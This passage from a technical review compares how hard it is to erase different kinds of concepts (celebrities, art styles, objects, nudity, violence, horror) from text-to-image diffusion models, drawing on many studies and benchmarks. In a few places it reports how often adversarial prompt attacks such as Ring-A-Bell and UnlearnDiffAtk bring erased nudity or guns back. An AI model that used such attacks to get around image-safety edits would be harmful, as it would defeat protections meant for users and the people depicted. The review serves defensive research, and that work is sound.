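instead of 0.53. The mean over the seven methods drops from 0.59 to 0.29, slightly below the 0.34 for styles. UCE stays at 0.88. The assumption is extreme, since Receler surely left some real NSFW content behind. But it means that the detector could account for the whole gap between NSFW content and styles. It couldn't account for the gap between NSFW content and celebrities, whose mean is 0.03.

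The harm category in Ren and colleagues' data has a related problem. Q16 helped select the prompts and then judged the results, so "harm" partly means whatever Q16 flags. Their nudity figures, which use NudeNet, allow a cleaner comparison. Nudity had a higher residual rate than celebrities with seven of the ten methods, and a higher rate than objects with six. Nudity therefore seems harder to erase than celebrities, but it is much less clear whether it is harder to erase than objects such as churches or golf balls.

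Detectors also distort the results for the other categories. A face detector can't recognise a celebrity in a picture without a face, and Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) report in *TEA* that some of the methods they tested owe part of their success on celebrities to drawing no face. Such a model passes the test for "Tom Cruise" without producing a usable picture of a man.

For styles, the error can go in the opposite direction. In one example from Moon and colleagues, the prompt was for the painter Édouard Manet sitting at a café. Their detector classified Manet's style as still present, and its stated reasons included the man's beard, his hat and the garden setting. Figures for how often a style remains may therefore be too high when a detector can mistake a picture's subject for its style.

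### Differences within a category

Category averages hide large differences between individual concepts. With ESD, Moon and colleagues found residual rates of 0.07 for Taylor Swift and 0.29 for Leonardo DiCaprio, which makes DiCaprio harder to erase than nine of the ten painters. UCE's residual rate ranged from 0.01 for Pikachu to 0.14 for Stitch from Disney's *Lilo & Stitch*.

Results vary most between painters. Andy Warhol's style had the highest residual rate with all seven methods, from 0.26 with Receler to 0.84 with UCE. The study doesn't explain this, but the prompts may describe pictures that look like Warhol's even in another style, because the language model built them from each artist's recurring subjects. Van Gogh's style, which many studies use as their test case, was among the easiest to erase. With ESD, its residual rate was 0.04, compared with 0.49 for Warhol's. Papers that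 test only on Van Gogh probably make styles look easier to erase than they are.

The three NSFW targets had nearly identical averages, between 0.58 and 0.59, but the hardest one to erase depended on the method. Receler left 0.32 of nudity and 0.51 of disturbing images, while MACE left 0.77 of nudity and 0.34 of disturbing images.

The ranking mostly holds up in other languages. Moon and colleagues translated 1,000 prompts per target into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese. The unedited model responds differently to translated prompts, so each category needs a new baseline. The baseline rose to 0.686 for celebrities but fell to 0.510 for characters, 0.438 for styles and 0.322 for NSFW content. Dividing by these baselines still gave NSFW content the highest residual rate with six of the seven methods. The paper's main results and appendix give somewhat different NSFW figures, but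 in both, UCE left more than three quarters of the NSFW content.

With every method, styles were slightly easier to erase when prompts were translated than when they were in English. Celebrities were the unusual case after Concept Ablation, which left Tom Cruise in 0.5% of images and Taylor Swift in 2.1% with English prompts, but in 37.5% and 44.4% with translated ones. Their names are the same in all six languages, so this edit seems to depend on the words around the name.

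The team also used Ring-A-Bell, an attack that searches for prompts whose CLIP representation is close to the target concept's. It brought back celebrities in fewer than 5% of images, whichever erasure method was used. For NSFW content, it succeeded in 80% of images from the unedited model, 78% after UCE and 39% after Receler.

### What each kind of concept costs to erase

The methods that do make progress on erasing NSFW content tend to damage other concepts. After Moon and colleagues erased NSFW content with ESD, collateral damage to neighbour concepts was 0.80, compared with 0.43 when the target was a character. For MACE, the figures were 0.78 and 0.34. The neighbours included "baby", "doll" and "machine", and ESD's model failed to draw a recognisable example of any of them in ten attempts each. UCE's model drew all three every time, but UCE had removed hardly any NSFW content.

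Erasing characters and celebrities also has side effects. *TILDE* (George, Murata and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven methods on four objects, three styles and a mixed group of two celebrities and two cartoon characters. The mixed group was the easiest to erase with ten of the methods, but erasing it left the models worst at drawing related concepts. On average, they drew these correctly in 41% of images after a celebrity or character was erased, compared with 57% after a style and 66% after an object.

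This seems to conflict with Ren and colleagues' finding that, after most methods removed a single celebrity, the model still drew other celebrities well. The two results may be compatible, because the group in *TILDE* includes cartoon characters and "related" is a loose term. Either way, a low residual rate for a famous face is weak evidence of how the removal affected similar faces.

### Why styles and objects trade places

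Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) compared styles with objects in *UNLEARNCANVAS*. They used a commercial photo editor to render each of 400 photographs, covering 20 kinds of object, in 60 styles. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the results and then erased one style or object at a time. Their main score, unlearning accuracy, is the share of images generated from prompts for the erased concept that a classifier does not recognise as that concept.

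Seven of the nine methods tested did better on styles than on objects. The gaps were largest for FMN, which scored 88.48% on styles and 45.64% on objects, and SEOT, which edits the text embedding and scored 56.90% and 23.25%. SalUn scored nearly the same on both, while SPM did better on objects (71.25%) than on styles (60.94%).

George and colleagues used real styles (Van Gogh, Monet and cartoon) on the same base model, without fine-tuning it on artificial ones first. Five methods appear in both studies, including EDiff, which treats forgetting as a constrained optimisation problem, and SHS, which first picks out the parameters to change. The table's first two columns come from Zhang and colleagues and the last two from George and colleagues. All figures are percentages of images without the target. ESD has two figures in the last columns because George and colleagues tested both ESD-u and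 ESD-x.

| | Photo-editor styles | Objects | Real styles | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 99 | 92 | 55, 70 | 74, 77 |
| UCE | 98 | 94 | 29 | 62 |
| EDiff | 92 | 87 | 32 | 39 |
| SHS | 96 | 81 | 80 | 84 |
| AC | 61 | 47 | 86 | 61 |

The order flips for four of the five, most likely because the studies use "style" to mean different things. A photo-editor style is a uniform effect that the model learned from a few hundred pictures, always under the same label. A classifier identified the right style in 98% of images from Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuned model. In a similar test with real paintings, the figure for one model was only 56.7%. The model presumably learned Van Gogh's style from many more pictures and descriptions, so there are more ways to prompt it.

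General damage to the model also raises some of the style scores, because an image counts as a success if the classifier can't recognise the target style, even if the model now draws every style badly. When FMN erased a style, the classifier recognised only 57% of images in other styles, but when FMN erased an object, it recognised 91% of images of other objects. The classifier recognised the erased style about 0.20 times as often as other styles, and the erased object about 0.60 times as often as other objects. Objects are still harder to erase on this measure, but the gap is smaller than in the raw scores. UCE also damaged other styles, which the classifier recognised in only 60% of images.

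The classifier also makes some objects look hard to erase. After ESD erased an object, the model's pictures often had no clear subject, only textures that resembled waves or trees, and the classifier labelled many of them "sea" or "trees". ESD therefore scored poorly when the target was the sea, but that score probably reflects the classifier's labelling more than any difficulty in erasing the sea.

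A method's design can also suit it to one kind of target, because an object fills only part of a picture while a style fills all of it. Cassano and colleagues note that SAeUron, which uses sparse autoencoders, works better on styles than on objects in the photo-editor test. Their own patch-overwriting method raised the average score for objects to as much as 95.33%, 3.82 percentage points above earlier autoencoder methods. But it needs to copy from patches that don't contain the target and uses random noise when there are none, so it could hardly work on a style. MACE's segmentation step also favors objects, and Ren and colleagues left that step out when they used MACE on styles.

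Combinations of a style and an object are harder to erase than either alone. Zhang and colleagues tested whether methods could erase, for example, dogs in Van Gogh's style while keeping other dogs and other Van Gogh pictures. The average unlearning accuracy was 56%, compared with 82% for styles and 70% for objects. ESD reached 91%, but its model then drew other objects in the same style correctly only 5% of the time.

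There may be no general answer to whether styles or objects are harder to erase. For real styles and ordinary objects, the evidence leans toward styles being harder, since eight of the eleven methods in *TILDE* did worse on them. MACE, one of the three exceptions, scored 100% on styles only because it damaged the model so badly that the model then drew unrelated concepts correctly in just 1% of images. *TILDE* also tested only three styles and four objects, and the results for Warhol and Van Gogh show how much the choice of style can matter.

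### Newer methods and models

The gaps shrink with better methods. *TILDE*'s method penalises only images whose CLIP similarity to the target exceeds a threshold. George and colleagues report that it removed the target from 99% of images for celebrities and characters, 97% for objects and 88% for styles, compared with 92%, 62% and 29% for UCE in the same test. The order is the same for both methods, but the gap between the easiest and hardest kinds is 63 percentage points with UCE and 11 with *TILDE*'s method.

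Erasure of explicit content has improved even more, at least on old models. *TEA* retrains only the text encoder, so that a discriminator network can no longer distinguish a prompt containing the target concept from a safe version of it. Farashah and colleagues tested it on three sets of prompts designed to get nudity past an erasure. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, these prompts produced nudity 92.6% of the time before erasure, 43.4% after UCE, 32.6% after ESD and 1.1% after *TEA*. Two other recent methods that alter the text encoder, AdvUnlearn and DES, also stayed below 2%.

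On the same model, *TEA* left fewer than 1% of erased celebrities recognisable, even with ten erased at once. Its results show that the failures of UCE and ESD on nudity are not an unavoidable feature of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They don't prove that nudity is now as easy to remove as a face, because the detectors and prompts differ. Nudity also needed more training prompts, with 50 for explicit content, 20 for an artist and 10 for each celebrity. Each prompt was paired with five safe versions. The explicit-content tests covered only nudity, so they can't show whether the same approach would work on violence.

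Results for styles are harder to compare with those for the other categories, because Farashah and colleagues measured only how much images differed from the originals. On a scale where larger numbers mean a bigger visible change, *TEA* changed pictures in Van Gogh's style by 0.40 and those in other artists' styles by 0.18. These numbers don't measure how often Van Gogh's style remained.

Results on newer image models are less encouraging. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, *TEA* cut the success of the nudity prompts from 42.8% to 7.5%, a residual rate of 0.18, compared with 0.01 on version 1.4. The two rival methods tested on version 3.5 left about 25%. There are no matching results for celebrities.

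Ren and colleagues tested several kinds of concept on Stable Diffusion 3, using five of the older methods. Celebrities were still the easiest to erase on average, with a mean residual rate of 0.31, and harm the hardest, at 0.90. Objects had a mean of 0.60 and nudity 0.72. Characters changed the most, from being as easy to erase as celebrities on version 1.4 to a mean of 0.80 on Stable Diffusion 3. ESD and SPM left them in every image. These figures are rough, since the detection rates after erasure for celebrities, characters and objects are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests that each rests on only 28 images.

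## Breadth: how many words, scenes and subtypes a concept covers

The gap between celebrities and explicit content may exist because explicit content is a broader concept. But "broad" can refer to either semantic spread or granularity. Semantic spread is how many different words, descriptions and scenes can call up a concept. Granularity is a concept's level in a hierarchy of categories, from broad (vehicle) to narrow (one car model).

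The range of prompts that can produce a concept doesn't always match the number of subtypes it has. Nudity has few subtypes, but prompts about a bath, a life-drawing class or a Renaissance Venus can all produce it. "Vehicle" is one plain word that covers many subtypes, such as cars, boats and trains. A named person has few subtypes and a narrow range of prompts, since hardly anything except the name produces the face.

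A developer can list the subtypes of "vehicle" and erase them one at a time, but nobody can list every scene that might contain nudity or violence.

### Why an edit to a few words leaves other routes open

UCE shows the mechanism most clearly, because its edit has an exact formula. Novello and Tonello (2026), in *EMPTY SPACE*, write out its full objective, which also penalises any change to the original matrix. Suppose a developer erases one target with embedding $c$ and lists nothing to preserve. Solving for the new matrix shows how much the output changes for any other embedding $x$:

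$$(W - W^{\text{old}})\,x = \frac{c^T x}{\|c\|^2 + \lambda}\,\big(v^* - W^{\text{old}} c\big)$$

The term in brackets is the full edit, which changes the target's output to its replacement's. The fraction in front is the share of that edit applied to $x$. If all embeddings have the same length and the penalty weight $\lambda$ is small, this fraction is roughly the cosine similarity between $x$ and the target. An embedding with a similarity of 0.9 to "nudity" gets about 90% of the edit, while one with a similarity of 0.2 gets about 20%, and its image may hardly change.

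Fine-tuning methods have no such formula. But ESD also trains only on the few words the developer supplies, so its effect probably fades similarly for prompts far from those words.

Prompts that don't name the concept matter little when erasing a celebrity, whose face rarely appears without the name, but they matter a lot when erasing unsafe images. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, had three people label each of 8,015 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 for nudity, violence and horror, and also scored how offensive each prompt's wording was. Every prompt from the forum 4chan was highly offensive, but only 23% of the resulting images were unsafe. On Lexica, a site where people share generated pictures, 1% of the prompts were highly offensive, yet 54% of the images were unsafe.

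Ordinary context can also bring back an erased concept. *SELECT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that no longer responds to "blood" but still draws blood-like stains when a prompt contains "red", "wound" and "stain".

### Erasing a category leaves its members

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* tests granularity with a benchmark called SEE (Side Effect Evaluation). It arranges 79 everyday objects under 11 categories. Each object also has variants with up to three attributes:

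- size (small, medium or large)
- colour (red, green or blue)
- material (wooden, rubber or metallic)

The prompts for "car" include "red car" and "small red wooden car". Each object has 64 prompts, for a total of 5,056. The researchers applied six methods (UCE, RECE, MACE, SPM, ESD and AdvUnlearn) to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated four images per prompt.

In one test they erased a category by its name and then prompted for its members and their variants. The table shows the percentage of images in which CLIP recognised the category. The results after erasure are averages over the six methods.

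| Category erased | Objects in it | Before | After | Residual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 10 | 92.6 | 92.7 | 1.00 |
| Outdoor | 5 | 91.0 | 90.9 | 1.00 |
| Appliance | 5 | 91.0 | 89.9 | 0.99 |
| Vehicle | 8 | 95.7 | 93.9 | 0.98 |
| Furniture | 6 | 97.0 | 92.8 | 0.96 |
| Food | 10 | 94.3 | 89.9 | 0.95 |
| Sports | 10 | 88.3 | 83.3 | 0.94 |
| Electronic | 6 | 86.0 | 80.0 | 0.93 |
| Accessory | 5 | 91.7 | 79.3 | 0.86 |
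| Indoor | 7 | 86.0 | 60.7 | 0.71 |
| Kitchen | 7 | 94.5 | 63.5 | 0.67 |

Erasing "vehicle" barely affected images of cars and bicycles. In seven of the 11 categories, every method left the category recognisable in more than 80% of images. Results varied little between methods. For vehicles, they ranged from 91.6% with MACE to 95.4% with RECE.

The correlation between the number of objects in a category and its residual rate is only about 0.1. This suggests that having many subtypes doesn't make a category harder to erase, though the number of objects in a benchmark is a crude stand-in for the number of subtypes a model knows. The two categories that lost the most, "kitchen" and "indoor", are also odd targets because they describe places rather than things. CLIP may label a picture of a fork "kitchen" partly because of the background, so an edit that removed kitchens could lower the score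 while leaving the fork.

A simpler explanation is that the prompt "a photo of a car" doesn't contain the word "vehicle", so an edit tied to that word barely affects the output. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the developer wanted, but it is a serious problem for anyone who hoped to remove a whole category by naming it once.

### Variants that still contain the name

SEE also tests single objects, where the failures are harder to explain. After four of the methods erased "cup", the share of images with a recognisable cup fell from 92% to between 8% and 10%. But the average share across all the objects and their variants fell only from 93% to between 23% (RECE) and 34% (SPM). Targets survived more often as the prompt added attributes. In one example, the model stopped drawing "a bird" but still drew a red bird, whichever method was used.

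These prompts still contain the target's name. CLIP encodes each word together with the words before it, so "bird" has a different embedding in "red bird" than it has alone, and an edit aimed at one may not fully affect the other. This can't be the full explanation, because the celebrity prompts in Moon and colleagues' benchmark also surround the name with clothing and settings, yet the celebrities mostly stay erased.

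The number of variants can't explain the differences between objects either, because every object in SEE has 63. After RECE, the target remained in 73% of images for teddy bears and 13% for toasters. Part of this gap arises because the unedited model drew a recognisable toaster in only 38% of images, compared with 97% for teddy bears. Dividing by those baselines still leaves a gap, with residual rates of 0.75 for teddy bears and 0.35 for toasters. With UCE, the residual rates were much closer, at 0.36 and 0.29.

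Listing the variants helps if the developer erases them one after another. When the researchers erased all 63 variants of "couch" or "teddy bear" in a single edit, the models still generated the object. When they erased the variants in sequence, none of the models generated a teddy bear, although those edited with RECE and MACE still generated couch-like objects. This comparison measures only how often the target still appears, and dozens of successive edits could well do more damage to the rest of what the model can generate.

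Another side effect is attribute leakage, in which the model applies an adjective meant for the erased object to something else. With prompts such as "a wooden bench and a bird", the second object took on the attribute in 35% of images before erasure, compared with 52% after erasure with UCE and up to 61% with SPM. In one case, a model from which benches had been erased drew a wooden bird. Size words leaked more than colours or materials.

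Leakage suggests that the edit weakens the noun but not the rest of the prompt. This does little harm when the remaining words are "small" and "blue", but for a concept such as violence, they may be enough to describe the whole scene.

### How much ground one keyword covers

Chen and colleagues came closer to measuring semantic spread itself. They collected 84 keywords for unsafe content from nine sources, including platform rules and earlier papers. Some were useless alone. The word "suicide", for instance, tended to produce pictures that were merely sad. They ended up with 14 terms:

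- for nudity, "genitalia", "seductive", "sex" and "nudity" itself
- for violence, "blood", "corpse", "fight", "weapons" and "violence" itself
- for horror, "disturbing", "human flesh", "exposed bone", "distorted face" and "horror" itself

They then suppressed one term at a time with negative prompting and checked how this affected images from prompts about the other terms in the same theme. Suppressing "nudity" removed 80% of the unsafe images from prompts about sex and 60% from prompts about genitalia. Suppressing "seductive" removed only 20% of the unsafe images from prompts about nudity.

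On average across all the terms in a theme, erasing the best single keyword removed 85% of unsafe images for nudity, 74% for violence and 65% for horror. The best keywords for the first two were "nudity" and "violence", but for horror it was "human flesh", and erasing "horror" removed only 57%. These figures are rough because each comparison seems to rest on 20 images or fewer, but they rank the themes in a plausible order, with nudity the easiest to cover with one word and horror the hardest.

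Chen and colleagues also compared the full lists with shorter ones: "nudity" alone, "violence" and "blood", and "horror" and "human flesh". The table gives residual rates on the I2P prompts, with the short list's rate before the arrow and the full list's rate after it.

| | Nudity | Violence | Horror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative prompting | 0.18 → 0.17 | 0.13 → 0.05 | 0.33 → 0.26 |
| SLD (strong setting) | 0.11 → 0.09 | 0.08 → 0.03 | 0.25 → 0.17 |
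| AdvUnlearn | 0.18 → 0.28 | 0.22 → 0.06 | 0.56 → 0.55 |
| UCE | 0.51 → 0.35 | 0.59 → 0.35 | 0.89 → 0.95 |
| ESD-x | 0.52 → 0.58 | 0.65 → 0.60 | 0.83 → 0.83 |
| ESD-u | 0.28 → 0.36 | 0.85 → 0.82 | 0.93 → 0.98 |
| SPM | 0.94 → 0.92 | 0.88 → 0.81 | 0.93 → 0.90 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of list perform comparably, but some individual results changed a lot, in both directions. With extra keywords, the violence remaining after UCE fell from 0.59 to 0.35, but ESD-u and AdvUnlearn became worse at erasing nudity. The longer list may have made them worse by spreading the same amount of training over more targets.

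Extra keywords didn't reliably narrow the gap for the broadest theme. With negative prompting and SLD, the gap between nudity and horror shrank from about 0.14 to 0.09, but with UCE it grew from 0.37 to 0.60. The results may also be biased toward the full lists, because the detector checked each image using questions about the same keywords.

More training images had a similar effect. Some methods learn the target from images, and Chen and colleagues tested these with 20, 200 or 1,000 images per theme. The results for Concept Ablation and MACE hardly changed. SalUn improved a lot, but mainly on the narrower themes. Going from 20 to 1,000 images lowered its residual rate from 0.75 to 0.03 for nudity and from 0.70 to 0.05 for violence, but only from 0.96 to 0.54 for horror.

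The extra images also reduced picture quality more for horror, the concept they helped least to erase. SalUn's FID, which measures how far a model's pictures are from real photographs (lower is better), rose from 17.9 to 23.7 when it erased nudity and from 18.9 to 46.6 when it erased horror.

This fits the idea that horror is hard to erase because so many things can evoke it. But Chen and colleagues point out that horror is also more abstract than nudity and often depends on mood rather than on any visible object. Their detector was right about horror in only 89% of images, so some of the horror it detected after erasure could be false alarms.

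### The best wording depends on the model

A wording that works on one model may not be the best on another. Novello and Tonello built a variant of UCE called SPACE, which also pushes most of the edited weights to zero. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the plain target "nudity" worked. On SDXL, whose key and value matrices have 340 million weights compared with 19 million in Stable Diffusion 1.5, they got better results by replacing "nude woman" with "woman with clothes". On Juggernaut-XL, the best target was "naked".

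Model size can't be the only reason, since Juggernaut-XL is a fine-tuned version of SDXL and is the same size. The erasure method also matters. UCE did worse with the more specific wordings, so the comparison kept "nudity" for it. Novello and Tonello noticed all this while setting up their experiments, and the size of the effect is unclear.

Their SDXL results also suggest that an edit can affect more than the words it targets. When the target was "nude woman", detections of bare female breasts fell from 24 to three, and detections of bare male chests fell from eight to two, although these counts are small. Choosing a target therefore takes some trial and error, because a narrower phrase may cover more of the concept than the obvious general word.

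### Why "church" resisted

Churches are a useful test of the breadth explanation because they are ordinary objects with a plain name. Fuchi and Takagi (2024), in *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*, tried to erase them by applying gradient ascent to the text encoder alone, using four photographs of the target. The process takes less than ten seconds, and the small change to the encoder tends to turn the target into a related concept. For example, "Snoopy" becomes a dog.

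In Fuchi and Takagi's experiment, the model stopped generating Snoopy and the Eiffel Tower early in training, but it generated bananas until the fifth and final pass through the photographs and still generated churches at the end. Fuchi and Takagi suggest that "church" may cover a large region of the text encoder's space, which would make it hard to move the whole concept with a small change. That region could include gothic cathedrals, white wooden chapels and stone village churches.

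This is plausible, but they are guessing and didn't measure the region. The method also failed on parachutes, which don't seem to have many names or subtypes. Bananas aren't an obviously broad concept either, and Fuchi and Takagi attribute their slow disappearance to how often common nouns appear in training data.

Four photographs may have been too few to erase churches. With two, the Eiffel Tower was still visible in some images, and with none it was clearly recognisable. Churches vary more in appearance than the Eiffel Tower does, so erasing them might take more photographs. That visual variety would also be a kind of breadth, separate from breadth in text.

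Other methods erase churches without unusual difficulty, at least on direct prompts. In Lu and colleagues' tests, which included churches, STEREO removed essentially every target. ESD-u failed so rarely that churches could have appeared in at most about 13% of images, even if every failure was a church. The resistance Fuchi and Takagi found may therefore come largely from their method's small, brief change to the text encoder.

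### Covering more descriptions: TICoE

If the problem is that an edit covers too few descriptions, training on more of them should help. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Prompts*, do this with a method called TICoE. GPT-5 first writes a set of varied descriptions of the target. For a church these include "gothic church", "ancient stone church" and "church tower". Each training step then uses a random blend of their embeddings:

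$$e = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i e_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Because the weights are positive and add up to one, every blend lies between the descriptions. Over many steps, training covers the region the descriptions enclose rather than a single point. The rest of the training target is the same as ESD's, except that TICoE also uses reference pictures of the concept at several sizes.

Li and colleagues tested how the number of descriptions affects erasure by erasing guns and then running UnlearnDiffAtk, which searches for adversarial prompts. The attack brought guns back in 38% of cases without the blend of descriptions, 26% with 10 descriptions, and 12% with 20. It succeeded in 2% of cases against the final version, which seems to use about 30.

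But the figure then rose to 20% with 40 descriptions and 22% with 50. These percentages are all multiples of two, which suggests that each is based on about 50 attempts, and repeating the training might give a different pattern. There is fairly good evidence for using several descriptions, but only weak evidence for any particular number.

The reference pictures helped too. Without that part of the method, the attack succeeded 16% of the time. But using pictures can damage other concepts, because a model may learn to avoid anything that looks similar. When Co-Erasing, an earlier method that also uses pictures, erased guns, the share of recognisable cameras fell from 93% to 40%, while TICoE kept it at 92%.

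The gun experiment shows that wider coverage can make erasure more robust. Li and colleagues would need to run the same comparison on a narrow concept and find a smaller gain to show that wider coverage closes the gap between broad and narrow concepts.

### Choosing a better replacement: SELECT

Zhang and colleagues compare broad and narrow concepts, but they change the replacement rather than the description of the target. *SELECT* picks a replacement for each target instead of using a fixed one, such as the empty prompt or a general word like "sky".

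They began by measuring how widely an erasure spreads through the model. They took the original model, swapped in one cross-attention layer at a time from an erased copy, and recorded how much the target faded. If layer $u$ accounts for a share $p(u)$ of the total effect, the dispersion over all the layers $U$ is

$$D = \frac{1}{|U|}\exp\Big(-\sum_{u \in U} p(u)\log p(u)\Big)$$

If four of 16 layers share the effect equally, $D$ is 4/16, or 0.25. If one layer does everything, it is 1/16.

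Zhang and colleagues compared 100 celebrities, 100 artists and 100 objects. Celebrities had the most concentrated effects and were the easiest to suppress, whatever replaced them. Artists' styles and objects had more dispersed effects, and more of the target remained after suppression. Within each group, concepts with more dispersed effects also tended to be harder to suppress. "Dog", for example, was more dispersed and harder to suppress than "corgi".

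This measurement shows where in the network an edit takes effect, not the concept's semantic spread, meaning how many words or scenes can call it up. It also relies on an erased copy of the model, so the result could partly reflect the erasure method.

The main test used SPEED, a formula-based method like UCE. The table gives the percentage of images in which CLIP still recognised the target. Before erasure, the average across the nine targets was 98%.

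| Target | Empty prompt | General word | *SELECT*'s choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 97.5 | 74.5 | 3.0 |
| Cat | 85.0 | 92.0 | 0.0 |
| Spider-Man | 37.5 | 18.5 | 0.0 |
| Corgi | 17.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| Watermelon | 15.5 | 23.0 | 0.0 |
| Banana | 6.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Pig | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Mean of nine targets | 45.9 | 35.6 | 0.5 |

Breadth alone can't explain which concepts in the table were harder to erase. With an empty prompt as the replacement, dogs were far harder to erase than corgis, as expected if broader concepts are harder to erase. But pigs were the easiest target, even though "pig" is about as general a word as "dog" or "cat", and Spider-Man, a single character, was harder to erase than a corgi.

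A better replacement reduced the gap between dogs and corgis from 80 percentage points to three without the developer having to list any breeds. Much of the resistance must therefore have come from the way the edit worked rather than from a fixed property of "dog". The average for synonyms and variants also fell, from 44% when the replacement was a general word to 8% with the better one. These tests used only three to five synonyms per target, far fewer than the range of prompts people use for nudity or violence.

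*SELECT* finds a replacement by using a language model to generate siblings of the target, meaning concepts in the same category that can't also be the target. It discards siblings that evoke the same associations as the target, then chooses the one that reads most naturally in the target's place. It adds the best of the remaining siblings to the list of concepts to preserve, which may account for part of the improvement.

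*SELECT* had only small drawbacks in these tests. Recognition of neighbour concepts averaged 92.5% with *SELECT* and 91.6% with a general word. When used with SPEED on celebrities, *SELECT* cut recognition of the erased faces from 24.2% to 12.7%, while recognition of the other celebrities fell from 89.3% to 88.7%. With MACE, which already left only 2.5% of the erased faces recognisable, the combined score for erasing and preserving got slightly worse.

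In a separate test on ten targets, Zhang and colleagues compared five types of replacement. Those that overlapped with the target suppressed it least and did the least damage, while unrelated ones suppressed it more strongly and did the most damage. The stronger suppression from unrelated replacements seems inconsistent with the main test, in which general words such as "sky" left most cats and dogs in place. In both tests, siblings best balanced removing the target with preserving the concepts around it.

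## Overlap with other concepts: visual distinctiveness and entanglement

A better replacement helps, but a target may share so much with related concepts that removing it harms them whichever replacement is used. Erasing horses seems likely to make a model worse at generating donkeys, while erasing a more isolated concept might do very little damage. If so, overlap would mainly affect how much an erasure harms other concepts, and perhaps only indirectly whether the target disappears.

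### Three kinds of overlap

Concepts can overlap in how they look, in what they mean and in how the model represents them. A concept is visually distinctive when few other concepts share its appearance. Researchers usually measure similarity of meaning by comparing text embeddings or by asking a language model to rank related concepts. They measure overlap inside the model by comparing its activations when it generates each concept.

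Two concepts can overlap in meaning, appearance or the model's activations, and these measures can disagree. A lock and a key are close in meaning but look nothing alike. A gun and a camera differ in meaning, but when Co-Erasing, a picture-based method, erased guns, it also damaged the model's images of cameras. Li and colleagues call this "visual entanglement" and attribute it to shared shapes or poses. A castle and a palace are similar in both appearance and meaning, but may overlap only slightly in the model's activations.

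### The entanglement coefficient

In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) argue that overlapping activations force a trade-off between removing a target concept thoroughly and preserving its neighbours. They try to prove this mathematically and then test it.

Their argument starts with a concept's activation region. They give Stable Diffusion 1.4 a prompt $p$, stop halfway through its 50 denoising steps, and record the output of the cross-attention layer in the middle of the U-Net. They then average that output over the image to get one list of numbers, $\Phi(p)$. The activation region $R_c$ contains the lists for all prompts that make the model draw concept $c$. These lists are isolated points, which have no volume, so the enlarged region $R_c^{(\rho)}$ also includes everything within a radius $\rho$ of them.

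The entanglement coefficient κ is the fraction of the target's region that other concepts also occupy. For a target $u$,

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{vol}\Big(R_u^{(\rho)} \cap \bigcup_{c \neq u} R_c^{(\rho)}\Big)}{\text{vol}\Big(R_u^{(\rho)}\Big)}$$

It is 0 if no other concept enters the target's region and 1 if other concepts cover all of it. Computing these volumes directly is not feasible, so Wang and colleagues estimate κ from samples:

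1. They fill 50 prompt templates with the target, ten possible neighbours and three unrelated controls, such as a cactus or a jellyfish.
2. They average each concept's activations and keep the possible neighbours whose average is close to the target's. "Close" means below the 25th percentile of the distances between all pairs in the group.
3. They set $\rho$ to the median distance between two of the target's own activations.
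4. They count the share of the target's activations that have at least one neighbour activation within $\rho$.

If 40 of 50 horse activations have a pony, mare or donkey activation that close, the estimate is 0.8. The estimates for the five main targets are below.

| Target | κ | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.89 | puppy, labrador, husky, beagle, retriever |
| Bear | 0.82 | grizzly, panda, polar bear, koala, cub |
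| Horse | 0.81 | pony, mare, donkey, stallion, foal, zebra, mule |
| Cat | 0.77 | kitten, lynx, leopard, tiger, cheetah |
| Castle | 0.27 | fortress, palace, citadel, keep, manor, cathedral |

The number of neighbours doesn't determine κ. Horse has seven neighbours and castle has six, but "mare" alone covers 78% of horse's activations, whereas castle's neighbours cover 5% to 12% each.

Some of the published details are inconsistent. Wang and colleagues report that castle's κ stays at 0.27 when a stricter cut-off leaves castle with only one neighbour, which is impossible if no single neighbour covers more than 12%. Values such as 0.27 and 0.89 also can't come from 50 activations, which would give multiples of 0.02.

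### Why overlap should cause damage

The proof needs measures of success and harm. An edit is ε-robust if no prompt of any kind makes the edited model draw the target with probability above ε. Harm, written γ, is the average distance the edit moves activations on prompts for other concepts.

Wang and colleagues then make two assumptions. One is smoothness: when an activation moves, the probability of drawing a concept changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved. The other is that a robust edit must move every activation in the target's region by at least some distance $\Delta$. The derivation goes like this:

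1. Take a prompt in the target's region. Before the edit the model draws the target with probability 1, and afterwards with probability ε at most, so the probability falls by at least $1-\varepsilon$.
2. By smoothness, a fall of that size requires the activation to move at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. So $\Delta \geq (1-\varepsilon)/L$.
3. Activations for other concepts that lie inside the target's region move at least that far too.
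4. Suppose that at least a fraction κ of the prompts for other concepts land in the shared part. Even if the edit moves nothing else, the average movement is at least $\kappa\Delta$.

Together these steps give

$$\gamma \;\geq\; \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

So if κ is above zero, perfect erasure (ε = 0) and perfect preservation (γ = 0) can't occur together.

Suppose an edit lets the target through 3.5% of the time and $L$ is 0.0034. For dog, with κ = 0.89, γ must then be at least 0.89 × 0.965 / 0.0034, or about 253. For castle, with κ = 0.27, the minimum is about 77. If the developer accepted dogs half of the time, the minimum for dog would fall to about 131. These are distances between activations, so they don't translate directly into a number of spoiled pictures.

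### Thirteen methods on five targets

Wang and colleagues tested the trade-off by applying thirteen methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4. They wrote indirect prompts using words that accompany the target in real captions, such as "jockey" and "racetrack" for horse. A CLIP classifier then assigned each image one of 65 labels.

Three of the methods appear in this report for the first time. CPE adds small gates and trains them to leave other concepts unchanged, TRUST fine-tunes only the neurons associated with the target, and SAFREE filters the target out of the prompt's embedding. In the table, neighbour preservation is one minus collateral damage, as a percentage, and control preservation is the same measure for unrelated concepts. All figures are averages over the five targets, except SAeUron's, which exclude castle.

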